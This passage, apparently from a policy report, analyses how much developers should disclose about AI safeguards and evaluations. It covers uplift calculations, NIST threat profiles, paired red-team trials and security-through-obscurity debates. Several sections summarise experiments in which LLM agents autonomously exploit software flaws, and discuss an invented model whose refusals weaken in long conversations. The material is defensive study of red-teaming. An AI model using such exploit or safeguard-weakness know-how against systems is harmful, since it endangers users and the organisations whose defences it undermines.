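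Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce examines OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes about redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to that committee. Transluce also plans to publish which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined.

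The rule about internal models is stricter than a redaction. If Transluce found a serious fault only in an unreleased model, its public report couldn't include the result even in general terms. The committee, which has authority over OpenAI, would know about the fault and could act on it, but outsiders would have to rely on the committee to do so.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce also says that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. This limits even the unredacted report, which can't include evidence that the evaluators never saw.

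### Summaries that lose the caveat

The staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 report shows how a short summary can lose important qualifications. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

Five of the sixteen participants had first given an answer other than the lowest option. Anthropic followed up and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model. One of the five never directly answered the question. METR proposed a more accurate summary: one participant had not directly answered, and after the follow-up the other fifteen put the chance below 50%.

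The "below 50%" also matters because it was the lowest answer available. An employee who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was zero, but "none believed" sounds much closer to zero. The reviewers expected Anthropic to correct the point about the missing answer. They agreed that the overall risk was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

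Rounding can mislead in a similar way when a figure is close to a threshold that readers care about. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

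"Less than two" was probably true, but a reader could reasonably have imagined 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader who had imagined 1.3 would have been less prepared for that second finding.

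A writer can guard against these failures by listing the master's caveats before drafting the summary and asking, for each one, whether a reader who didn't know it would be surprised to learn it later. The invented company's summary might leave out the date of its fraud test without misleading anyone, but it would need to say that testers wrote the requests only in English. If space is short, cutting a finding along with its caveat is usually better than keeping the finding alone.

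### Redactions that hide bad results

A company that wants to look safe may redact a result because it is embarrassing. Readers can't detect this just by counting how many redactions concern bad results, because an honest company would also redact mostly bad results. If the invented model had refused 97% of requests in long conversations, publishing the figure would have given fraudsters nothing to exploit. The 81% figure points to a weakness, so there is a security argument for withholding it.

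Apollo's terms don't allow a finding to be redacted just because it is unfavourable, which rules out the most obvious abuse. This doesn't help much when an unfavourable finding is also confidential, because OpenAI may still request the removal of the evidence behind it. In that case, Apollo's right to explain the effect of the removal is more useful.

The invented company could reduce suspicion by publishing the finding without the method. It could report that the safeguard performs materially worse in long conversations, but withhold the topics and wording that made it fail. It could also decide before each test what it will publish whatever the outcome, such as the test's name, the number of requests and the result to the nearest five percentage points. If it departed from that plan after a bad result, it would have to explain why.

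### Recovering a removed detail

Readers can sometimes work out what a company removed. Suppose the invented company publishes that its model helps with 3% of fraud requests in English and 5% in Spanish, and redacts the Polish figure until it has repaired the weakness. In the summary it keeps the average of 8% across the three languages. Because it sent the same number of requests in each, anyone can calculate:

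Polish rate = (3 × 8%) − 3% − 5% = 16%

The company would have to remove the average as well, or replace it with a range wide enough to leave the Polish figure uncertain. Advice can also reveal removed details. If the company removes "after twenty messages" from its results but tells builders to add a check after ten, a fraudster can guess roughly how long to keep chatting.

Releasing different versions of a document can also reveal what one of them withholds. A customer may repeat an exact figure that the public version gives only as a range. Someone may compare this month's card with last month's and see which sentence was removed. METR's (2025) review of how OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss originally mentioned differences between a published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the reference because it treats unreleased drafts as confidential. METR did so, disclosed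 the edit and reported that its conclusions hadn't changed.

People may be able to recover redacted details from the model itself. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to infer aspects of its size and design. Redacting those aspects from documents protects very little if the developer offers the probabilities to every customer.

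A black rectangle drawn over a line in a PDF can leave the words underneath, where a reader can select and copy them. Comments, earlier edits and file names may contain the same information. The company should delete the text itself and export a new file.

Before release, the company can give the finished version to a colleague who hasn't seen the master, along with the earlier versions, the customer documents and access to the model, and ask them to recover each removed detail. If they can work out the Polish figure in five minutes with a calculator, the company needs to redact more or accept that the release discloses it. Details that seem harmless separately may also help an attacker when combined, so the company has to review what remains as well as what it removed.

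## Modelling how disclosed details could help attackers

If a colleague can recover the redacted Polish figure in five minutes, the company knows that its release reveals the figure. But it doesn't yet know whether that figure or the two refusal rates would help a fraudster much.

To estimate how much a detail would help attackers, the company can describe the likely attackers, list what they already know and identify the step of an attack that the detail would make easier. It can then estimate how much the detail would change the resources an attacker needs or the chance of success, and subtract what defenders would gain from publication. It can repeat the estimate for combinations of details.

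Amironesei and Dunietz accept that the thoroughness, level of detail and kinds of information in documentation affect how likely it is to help attackers, but they don't offer a way to estimate the effect. NIST has a more detailed method for judging how people might misuse a model, and the company can adapt it to documents.

### Writing threat profiles

The method comes from the second draft of NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025), a set of voluntary guidelines covering large general-purpose models that someone could misuse to threaten public safety or national security. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments on the draft until 15 March 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists it as "processing consultation"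 from that date, and NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

NIST recommends that developers write threat profiles before they train a model. For documentation, a profile has to cover how the attacker would use both the document and the model. The table shows three profiles the company might write, each following the four-part structure in NIST's guidelines.

| Part | Lone fraudster | Fraud ring | Saboteur |
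|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Write messages that persuade people to pay fake invoices | Run thousands of scam conversations at once | Make the next version of the model give dangerous repair advice |
| Attacker | One person with little technical skill and a few free evenings | Twenty people with money, programmers and other AI tools | Someone with a grudge and basic technical skills |
| Use of the model and document | Reads the model card to learn when refusals weaken, then asks the model for help | Reads the card, but also tests the model automatically | Reads the training-data entry to learn where to plant false posts |
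| Harm | A few people lose money | Thousands of people lose money | Users injure themselves while following the advice |

The same detail can matter much more in one profile than in another. The refusal rates might encourage a lone fraudster who would otherwise have given up, while the ring would probably find the weakness by testing. NIST gives a similar reason for writing several profiles for one capability: a criminal organisation and a nation state might use automated discovery of software flaws differently.

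The profiles should be based on real data, case studies or expert opinion where possible. For chemical and biological misuse, NIST suggests describing attackers by their expertise, available time, access to materials and ability to use AI models. The company could describe fraudsters in much the same way, considering their access to bank accounts and lists of victims instead of laboratory materials.

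Detailed profiles take time, and in that field NIST considers them necessary mainly when a model may extend what malicious actors can do. The company can be similarly selective. For example, once it has checked that no attacker in the table would benefit from knowing the model's licence, it doesn't need to calculate the uplift from publishing that detail.

### What the attacker already knows

A developer should assess what a model adds to the tools attackers already have, which NIST calls its marginal risk. For a document, the developer also has to consider the information attackers already have. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, treats an attacker's knowledge separately from the attacker's goals and capabilities. This separation is useful because a document changes only the knowledge. Reading a model card doesn't make the ring's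 programmers more skilled, though they may know better where to apply their skill.

For each profile, the company can list what the attacker could learn from older model cards, research papers, news reports and other developers' documents. It should also list what the attacker could discover by using the model. In security research, a black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, while a white-box attacker knows the full design. Detailed documentation can give a black-box attacker some of the knowledge a white-box attacker has.

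Attackers might also learn a withheld detail through a leak. Suppose the company sends the refusal rates to 200 customers, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking them during the year. If the customers act independently, the chance that at least one leaks is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Not every fraudster would see the leak, but the company shouldn't assume that information shared with 200 firms will stay secret. For models themselves, NIST advises developers to rely on confidentiality only when they have sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access.

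### Finding the step that becomes easier

Causing harm usually takes a chain of tasks, and NIST points out that a model may help with only some of them. The lone fraudster has to find victims, obtain a persuasive message, collect the money and avoid being caught. Knowing the refusal rates could help only with the message. If the fraudster can't receive payments, a better message won't create any victims.

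Naming the step also helps the company test vague worries. If a security manager is uneasy about publishing the energy used in training, but nobody can say which part of any attack that figure would help with, the company has little reason to withhold it on security grounds.

The company then has to define what counts as success for the fraudster. Suppose publishing the refusal rates would raise the fraudster's chance of getting the message from this model from 10% to 30%. If the fraudster also has an independent 90% chance of getting one from a rival's model, the chance of getting it from at least one of them rises only from 91% to 93%. The 20-point rise measures misuse of the company's model, while the 2-point rise is closer to the effect on victims.

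Both figures are useful, but the company should say which it is using. The smaller one can also encourage complacency, because if every developer pointed to its rivals' weak safeguards, none would have much reason to protect its own model. In the calculation below, success means getting a usable scam message from the invented company's model.

### Calculating the uplift

The calculation needs three probabilities:

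- p₁ is the attacker's chance of success with the detail.
- p₀ is the chance of success without it.
- q is the chance that the attacker would learn the detail anyway if the company withheld it.

If the company publishes the detail, the attacker succeeds with probability p₁. If it withholds the detail, the attacker's chance of success is q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀. The uplift is the difference between the two, which simplifies to:

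Uplift = (1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)

Suppose p₁ is 0.30, p₀ is 0.10 and q is 0.6. These numbers and the company are invented. The uplift is 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08. Suppose also that lone fraudsters make 50 attempts a year, each lasting several evenings. If the company withholds the rates, their chance of success is already 0.22, so they would succeed 11 times. If it publishes them, they would succeed 15 times, which is four more.

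The 0.30 differs from the 19% of requests that the model failed to refuse in long conversations because a fraudster can make several requests during one attempt, and the separate filter also has to let an answer through. The company therefore can't simply copy a test result into the formula.

The estimate also has to subtract what defenders gain. Suppose publishing the rates leads customers to complain, and the company repairs the model so that even a fraudster who knows about the old weakness succeeds only 15% of the time. Fraudsters would then succeed an average of 7.5 times a year instead of 11. Publication would prevent 3.5 successes a year because, without it, 60% of the fraudsters would still learn about the weakness and the company would not have repaired it.

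The table shows how both results depend on q.

| q | Successes a year if withheld | Change if published without a repair | Change if publication prompts the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | +10 | +2.5 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | +7.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 11 | +4 | −3.5 |
| 0.9 | 14 | +1 | −6.5 |

Even with the repair, publication helps fraudsters if q is below 0.25 and hurts them if q is above it. The company therefore doesn't need to know q exactly if it is confident that q is well above or below 0.25.

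The company can also count the repair as a benefit of publishing only if it wouldn't have made the repair otherwise. Repairing the model quietly might do better than publishing. Suppose fraudsters who don't know about the old weakness would then succeed only 8% of the time. With q at 0.6, there would be about 6.1 successes a year, fewer than the 7.5 with publication. But this comparison is fair only if the company would make the repair without outside pressure. Evidence from past disclosures can help it judge how often publication prompts repairs.

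A slow repair also reduces the benefit. If the repair took three months, fraudsters would succeed at the higher rate until then, and publication would prevent only about 1.6 successes in the first year. If the repair took more than about five and a half months, publication would cause more successes that year than it prevented.

The number of attempts may not stay at 50. If publishing the rates attracted ten more attempts and nobody repaired the model, there would be 18 successes, seven more than if the company had withheld the rates. The company should estimate attempts separately for each choice, since a detail can attract attackers without helping them much once they start.

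Publication may also save attackers time. If a ring is certain to discover the weakness anyway, q is 1 and the formula shows no gain from publication. But if discovery would take two weeks, publication lets the ring spend those two weeks on other frauds. The company should therefore record how long discovery would take alongside the probabilities. It should also state what period q covers, because a ring might have a 10% chance of learning a detail within a week and a 90% chance within a year.

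Some benefits of publication don't reduce the number of successful attacks. For example, a bank might use the refusal rates to choose a more suitable model. The company should weigh such benefits separately from this calculation instead of converting them into prevented frauds.

### Combining details

Two details that are harmless separately can be harmful together. The saboteur, for example, wants to know where the company collects training data and when it will next do so. The table gives invented chances of success, assuming that the saboteur can't learn either detail elsewhere.

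| What the company publishes | Saboteur's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Neither detail | 2% |
| The forum's address | 3% |
| The date of the next collection | 2% |
| Both | 20% |

If two employees assessed these details separately, each would find an uplift of one percentage point or less and approve publication, but together the details add 18 points. Publishing the date adds nothing while the address is secret, and 17 points once the address is known.

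The company can remove most of this risk by withholding either detail, so it should withhold the one that readers need less, which is the date when it will next collect posts. Copyright owners and model hosts have uses for the address, but hardly anyone outside the company needs to know the date in advance. The company can publish the dates afterwards for hosts investigating an incident. If it collects posts in early March every year, though, the past dates will reveal the next ones, so it could vary the schedule.

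Checking every combination of details is impractical, since twenty details make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of all sizes. The company can start by estimating what each attacker could do with the whole planned release, together with everything it has already published. If the uplift is small, the company doesn't need to examine the combinations one by one, though it should check that a repair prompted by the release isn't hiding a harmful detail. If the uplift is large, staff can remove details that help with the same step of an attack and see how the estimate changes. They should remove details in groups as well as singly, because two details may reveal the same information.

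Combinations can also reveal future plans. Amironesei and Dunietz note that information about a dataset could let competitors or attackers draw conclusions about products still in development. If the invented company documented a new collection of Polish voice recordings, a fraud ring might guess that a Polish voice product was coming and prepare for it. The company should therefore repeat the assessment when its plans change, even if the documents stay the same.

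### Asking experts and searching public sources

The company can ask people who know about online fraud, such as bank investigators, to estimate p₀ and p₁. It should ask them separately at first, so that the most senior person doesn't influence everyone else, and request a range as well as a best guess. A concrete question is easier to answer than an abstract one about probability, so the company could ask, "Of 100 people like this lone fraudster, how many would get a usable message within a week?"

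The experts can then compare their reasons and revise their answers. If one says 15 and another says 60, they may be imagining different fraudsters, in which case the company needs another threat profile. The company can also include a few questions it already knows the answers to, such as how many testers succeeded in an earlier exercise, to see whose estimates are reliable.

Suitable experts may be hard to find. NIST warns that developers may lack the expertise to assess some risks, and that information about biological and chemical weapons may be closely guarded. It suggests that government agencies supply threat profiles in those fields, because these agencies know more about real attackers and past incidents.

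To estimate q, the company can ask people who haven't seen the detail to look for it. Suppose ten searchers each spend two days with public documents, the model and the AI tools a fraudster might have, and six find the weakness. The best estimate of q is 0.6, but with only ten searchers the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.8. With the earlier values of p₀ and p₁, that interval means that publishing without a repair would cause between two and seven extra successes a year.

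The searchers should know what kind of attack they are supporting but not what the hidden detail is. For example, if the company asks them how refusals change in long conversations, it tells them where to look. They should also record how long the search takes, to estimate how much time publication would save an attacker.

### Running paired red-team trials

A red team tries to defeat a system's safeguards so that the developer can find weaknesses. In a paired trial, the company gives two similar red teams the same task, time and tools, but gives the document to only one. The difference between their success rates estimates p₁ − p₀. If the company assigns people to the teams at random, it is less likely to mistake a difference in skill for an effect of the document.

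NIST's AI 800-1 describes most parts of this design, though not the exact design. It describes "uplift studies", in which people attempt a task with help from an AI system, and the company can test a document in a similar way. It also recommends giving a red team at least as much information about the model as an attacker would have. If the team lacks full information about the design of the safeguards, the developer should say so explicitly.

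Under this advice, the team without the document still needs access to everything already public, or the trial will overstate the uplift. The team with the document needs the complete planned release, because details may be more useful together.

The teams should also resemble the attackers. NIST recommends comparing their expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant threat actor and compensating for any shortfall, for example by giving them more access or dividing the task into parts. It also suggests choosing people who are independent of the developer, giving them an incentive to succeed, and considering whether to waive terms of service and legal liability. The company's own engineers might be more skilled than the lone fraudster, and they might not try as hard as the ring would because they worry about embarrassing colleagues.

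The task shouldn't put anyone at risk. Testers could try to obtain a message aimed at an invented person, and an expert could then judge whether a fraudster could use it. NIST recommends that a substitute task be at least as easy as causing the real harm. If well-informed testers still fail, the company has some reassurance, but if they succeed, a real attacker might still fail because the real task may be harder.

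Small trials give uncertain results. Suppose each team has 20 people working separately, and six succeed with the document while two succeed without it. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about:

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 20 + 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 20) ≈ 24 percentage points

The document may therefore have made no difference. The company would need about 60 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large, which may be more than it can afford for one line of a model card. It could save such trials for details that many legitimate readers want and that seem particularly useful to attackers.

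Testing the same people with and without the document would require fewer testers, but someone who has read it can't forget it. The company could have everyone try without it first, though they might then do better the second time because they had practised. AI agents avoid this problem because they can start each attempt with no memory of the last. The company could run an agent hundreds of times with the document and hundreds without it. The results would be better evidence about attackers who use similar agents than about a person working alone.

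Everyone who receives the document during a trial learns the sensitive detail, so the company needs confidentiality agreements and should fix any serious weakness it finds before publishing the result.

### NIST's limits on disclosure

NIST recommends that developers regularly publish transparency reports. The reports should describe the data and methods used to test a model's capabilities, risks and safeguards in as much detail as developers can disclose "without introducing risks to public safety". They should also describe the safeguards themselves in as much detail as developers can share "without rendering the safeguards ineffective".

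Both recommendations favour publication by default but limit it differently. In the invented example, publishing the refusal rates without a repair would raise fraudsters' chance of success from 22% to 30%. The safeguards would still be partly effective, stopping 70% of attempts. But four more attempts would succeed, so publication would introduce some risk, assuming the frauds were serious enough for the guidelines to apply. Because the rates are a test result that describes a safeguard, the company could reach opposite decisions depending on which recommendation it followed.

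Taken literally, the limit on disclosing test methods is very strict, since almost any useful detail might slightly increase some risk. The limit on disclosing safeguards is loose enough to allow disclosures that noticeably weaken them. NIST probably didn't intend either extreme. Neither limit requires a developer to say how much additional risk it is accepting, but an uplift estimate would let it do so.

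More detailed information can go to selected recipients. NIST recommends that developers share risk management practices with other developers and downstream deployers, "as appropriate", and share threat profiles with those groups and the public. It makes an exception for classified or highly sensitive details that aren't widely known. It also asks developers to weigh the benefits of transparency against the risks when choosing recipients and the level of detail. Some information might go only to national security authorities.

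Developers should also keep a summary of who receives information about their risk management and what kinds they receive. The invented company could use this summary when estimating q, because each new group of recipients makes a leak more likely.

The risk of describing a weakness also depends on timing. For safeguard assessments, NIST recommends considering what information about circumventing the safeguards may become public, whether the developer will learn of it first, and how quickly the developer could fix the problem. The company could ask the same questions about its own documents. A weakness it can repair in a day may be safe to describe next week, while one that requires a new model may stay sensitive for months.

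### Objections to the calculation

The formula can make guesses look like measurements. A manager can choose q to get the result they want, since a higher q favours publishing. To make this harder, the company could write down its estimates and reasons before calculating the result, or ask someone with no stake in the decision to choose q.

The company should also calculate the result for a range of inputs. If q is between 0.3 and 0.8, publication that prompts the repair prevents between 0.5 and 5.5 successes a year, so uncertainty about q doesn't change the decision. But with q at 0.6, publication stops being beneficial if the repair leaves fraudsters with more than a 22% chance of success, so the company would learn more by testing the repair than by refining its estimate of q.

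If every input is a guess and small changes to the inputs reverse the result, the managers can't use the calculation to decide whether to publish. It may still help them see what they disagree about. One may believe that fraudsters will find the weakness anyway, while the other doubts that publication will lead to a repair.

Rare but severe harms are harder to estimate. Suppose a detail about a different model raises the chance that an attack succeeds by 0.1 percentage points. If there are ten attempts a year and each success kills 1,000 people, publication causes an average of ten additional deaths a year. No affordable trial would detect an uplift this small. Even if all 300 testers failed, the true success rate could be about 1%. Realistic trials may also be too dangerous or unethical to run, as NIST acknowledges.

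The company could test individual steps of the attack instead. If testers can't complete an essential step even with the document, they probably can't carry out the whole attack. But their failure in a short trial doesn't rule out success by attackers who have years to work and different skills.

NIST recommends considering a "margin of safety", a buffer between the estimated risk and the real-world risk, and making it larger for risks that are more severe or less certain. For documentation, this could mean basing the decision on the highest plausible uplift instead of the best guess. The company should also total severe harms separately from ordinary ones, so that a reduction of 3.5 frauds doesn't cancel out a small increase in the chance of a mass poisoning.

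Too much caution also does harm, and someone with enough imagination can connect almost any detail to a disaster. Reviewers can limit such arguments by requiring them to name an attacker and the specific step the detail would help with, and by asking what else stands in the attacker's way. NIST observes that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk much more than a model does, and the same may be true of a document about a model.

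Earlier estimates become unreliable when attackers use AI, because an agent can search old documents, test a model repeatedly and combine scattered details faster than a person. If such tools raise q from 0.6 to 0.9, publishing the refusal rates without a repair would add one successful fraud a year instead of four. But even if the company withheld the rates, fraudsters would succeed 14 times a year instead of 11. Withholding the rates would therefore protect fewer people, and repairing the weakness would become more urgent.

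AI may make it riskier to release details that were safe because nobody had the patience to combine them. A person might never connect a forum's address in one document with a collection schedule in another, but an agent given both could do so in minutes. The company should give its searchers and red teams the AI tools that attackers have, and repeat the estimates when those tools improve. Before each release, it could also give an agent the new documents along with everything already public, and ask what the agent can work out that it couldn't from the public material alone.

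## Whether withholding details slows attackers

Withholding a detail improves security only if attackers do worse without it. If they would soon find it anyway, or couldn't use it, withholding it mainly harms legitimate readers. Cryptographers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether withholding details hinders attackers. More recently, researchers have tested this by giving AI agents different amounts of information about the same software flaws.

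### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a cipher must not need to be secret, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Petitcolas (2023) gives the modern form in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*: security must depend only on the choice of key, and designers should treat everything else as public.

A cipher's key is a secret value that users can change. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An attacker who knew everything else about the cipher and tried a trillion keys per second would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ years on average to find the right one.

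Kerckhoffs's principle tells designers to assume that the enemy knows the method, but it doesn't tell them to publish it, and the key is still secret. People often shorten the principle to "no security through obscurity", which makes it sound like a rule against all secrecy. *Security by Obscurity*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, explains why keys make better secrets than methods. Users can choose different keys for different places, which limits the damage when one leaks, and they can calculate how hard a random key is to guess. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, add that people often forget Kerckhoffs's third rule, which requires that users can change the key at will.

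Few details in a model's documentation resemble cryptographic keys. The invented company can't replace its model's weakness in long conversations as it would a password. It can easily change its filter's threshold of 0.72, but there are only about a hundred possible thresholds with two decimal places, so the threshold would make a weak key. Kerckhoffs's principle is a reason to build safeguards that still work when fraudsters understand them, but it doesn't settle what the company should publish about a safeguard that would stop working.

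*Security Through Obscurity*, an article from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, defends secrecy as an extra layer of protection. Secrecy gives attackers more work, and their probing may alert the defender. The writer helped popularise the slogan against obscurity but thinks people misuse it, since obscurity protects every flaw that attackers haven't discovered. The article still warns against relying mainly on secrecy, because a system that does so has little protection left once someone learns the secret, and an attacker who learns it unnoticed can use it for a long time.

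Secrecy can also remove the pressure to fix flaws. Schneier writes in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* (2004) that before people routinely published software flaws, companies denied that the flaws existed and didn't bother to fix them. Kerckhoffs similarly defended exposing the weaknesses of ciphers then in use, because foreign enemies might otherwise exploit them. Schneier gives no figures. His argument is compatible with the one from CERIAS, because secrecy may make a flaw harder to find at first and also make it more likely to remain unfixed.

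### When disclosure helps defenders

Military planners usually keep their defences secret, while open-source programmers publish their code. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argues that both can be right because they face different conditions. He sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they would help attackers and how much they would help defenders. The examples in the table come from the invented company.

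| | Helps attackers little | Helps attackers a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps defenders a lot** | Open source: a warning about a weakness that fraudsters would soon notice | Information sharing: the test requests that got past a safeguard, which evaluators and fraudsters could both use |
| **Helps defenders little** | Public domain: the name of the font in the user manual | Military: the date when the crawler will next collect forum posts |

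Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls the model "semi-mathematical" because Swire rates the effects as high or low without giving them numbers. He also doesn't test the model with data. The model is mainly useful for explaining why secrecy lasts longer in some settings than in others.

A hidden defence works best against the first attack. It doesn't stay hidden for long if attackers can easily try again, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Suppose each attempt has an independent 2% chance of revealing a secret. An army that can attack a base only once has only that chance of learning it, but a hacker who can probe a program 100 times has an 87% chance. Swire thinks that firewalls, mass-market software and encryption are usually closer to the hacker's case.

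Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, objected on a security mailing list that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't true when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker has only occasional access. Both situations occur with AI models. Anyone with a copy of an open model can test it indefinitely, while the provider of a closed model can watch for repeated misuse and block accounts. Some details are also much harder to discover by testing than others. A fraudster can learn by talking to the invented model that its refusals weaken, but not when the company plans to collect its next training data.

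Swire also says the open-source view assumes that disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design of defences, and spreads those defences to other people. Secrecy becomes more useful when any of these assumptions is false. Disclosure is most useful when a system has many outside users and its maker can't reach friendly users privately or order them to protect themselves. This supports the position of the invented company's head of customer support if many small firms build on the model without a contract.

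In a criticism published below Swire's *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Barry Fitzgerald said he thought Swire had exaggerated the difference between the two camps. Free-software licences require disclosure of code only to people who receive the program, so a programmer who never distributes a program can keep its code secret. On this view, people who download an open model have a stronger claim to its documentation than the general public.

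### Why repairs may be harder in AI

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that AI researchers have relied too much on lessons from software security. They were responding to a debate that began in 2019, when OpenAI delayed releasing its largest GPT-2 models because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text.

Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because programmers can patch it completely within weeks and computers install the patch automatically. Misuse of AI often exploits human habits, which a patch can't change. For example, criminals have used synthetic speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, and asking everyone to stop doing so would be disruptive.

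Detecting fakes may not solve the problem. Grover's developers, who built it to write false news articles, found that once their detector had removed the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect. A detector for synthetic voices might also have to monitor ordinary calls, and would sometimes raise false alarms.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to help attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. The invented company's lone fraudster is more likely to be in this zone than the fraud ring, which could find the weakness by testing. AI agents now lower both ends of the zone, because they help unskilled attackers use published details and help somewhat more skilled ones make the discovery without them.

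They also think researchers shouldn't justify publishing something by saying that someone else would soon publish it, because if everyone reasoned this way, nobody would withhold anything. A company that agreed with them would leave other developers' future publications out of q, the chance in the uplift formula that an attacker learns a detail anyway, and so would estimate more harm from publishing.

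They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does, but they don't measure either effect. They also leave out benefits unrelated to security, such as scientific progress.

Several researchers argued against withholding GPT-2. Rowan Zellers, who worked on Grover, argued that malicious actors could easily build their own models and that studying an attack helps people prepare for it. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, said researchers needed access to such tools to guard against misuse. Aaron Gokaslan and another master's student at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding the original was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe respond that many attackers are less capable than these students, and that far more people can reproduce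 a published idea than could have come up with it themselves.

Another reply is that a model card often describes a weakness that the developer may be able to repair, whereas the GPT-2 debate was about releasing a new capability. Shevlane and Dafoe themselves treat central control over repairs as a factor in favour of disclosure. If the invented company hosts its model, it can protect everyone at once by updating one filter. If thousands of people have downloaded the model, the company can't make them replace their copies, and the argument that AI is hard to repair becomes much stronger.

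### Giving AI agents more or less information

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of a simple agent, built around OpenAI's GPT-4, on 15 known software flaws. When the agent had the published description of each flaw, it exploited 13 of the 15 within five attempts. Without the descriptions, it correctly identified five flaws but exploited only one, so it had trouble exploiting them as well as finding them. The nine other models tested exploited none, even with the descriptions.

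Later experiments are larger or use more capable agents. *CVE-Bench* (2025) tested agents on 40 flaws in web applications. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects and counted a success when the agent triggered the flaw, which is easier than using it to take control. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents compiled programs without source code and, in some tests, the repaired version as well. An agent with both versions can compare them to see what the programmers changed.

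| Experiment | Detail given to the agent | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Published description | 7% | 87% |
| *CVE-Bench*, best results | Published description | 13% | 25% |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Description | 3.5% | 9% |
| Wijayadi and colleagues, GPT-5.6 | Repaired version of the program | 10% | 25% |
| Wijayadi and colleagues, GPT-5.6 | Description, when the agent already has the repaired version | 24% | 20% |

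The rows use different flaws, agents and definitions of success, so they don't measure progress over time. In the first four rows, extra information helped, though one agent in *CVE-Bench* did better without the description. GPT-4.1's success rate rose further when Wang and colleagues gave it more detail, including where the program crashed and then the repair.

The last row suggests that a description adds little when the attacker has a better source, such as the repaired program. In that case, OpenAI's agent exploited 12 of 50 programs without descriptions and 10 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A weaker agent, using the Chinese model Kimi K3, seemed to benefit slightly from descriptions. It triggered the flaws 70% of the time with them and 64% without, and its only exploit came with a description.

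Repairs can therefore reveal the flaws they remove. In the smaller comparison, on 20 programs, GPT-5.6 triggered the flaw in 18 when it had the repaired version and in 11 when it didn't. It exploited the flaw in five programs with the repaired version and two without it, too few to estimate the effect precisely. But Wijayadi and colleagues also examined all 26 successful attacks by the agents in their main test, and found that in 17 of them, differences between the two versions had led the agent directly to the flaw it exploited.

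These experiments limited how long the agents could work, so they are stronger evidence that missing information slows attackers than that it stops them. GPT-5.6's exploit rate rose from 11.7% to 25% when it had three attempts at a program instead of one. An attacker with enough money may be able to make up for a missing detail by paying for more attempts.

Agents have also become better at working from little information. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that the group behind the GPT-4 study later used teams of agents to exploit flaws without published descriptions. In *ExploitGym* (2026), the two best agents turned 157 and 120 known flaws into working attacks within two hours each, with standard defences switched off. *ExploitGym* doesn't compare different levels of knowledge.

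Wijayadi and colleagues' results also offer some support for Kerckhoffs's principle. The researchers rebuilt the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited in the main test, adding standard protections whose workings are public. The agent then exploited only two. One protection was a canary, a random value that a program checks for signs of tampering. One program created a new canary for every connection, so the agent couldn't build on earlier guesses. The protections probably account for only part of the fall from 20 to two, because the researchers chose programs that the agent had already exploited once. It might have failed on several of them in a second test even without the protections.

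### How disclosure affects repairs

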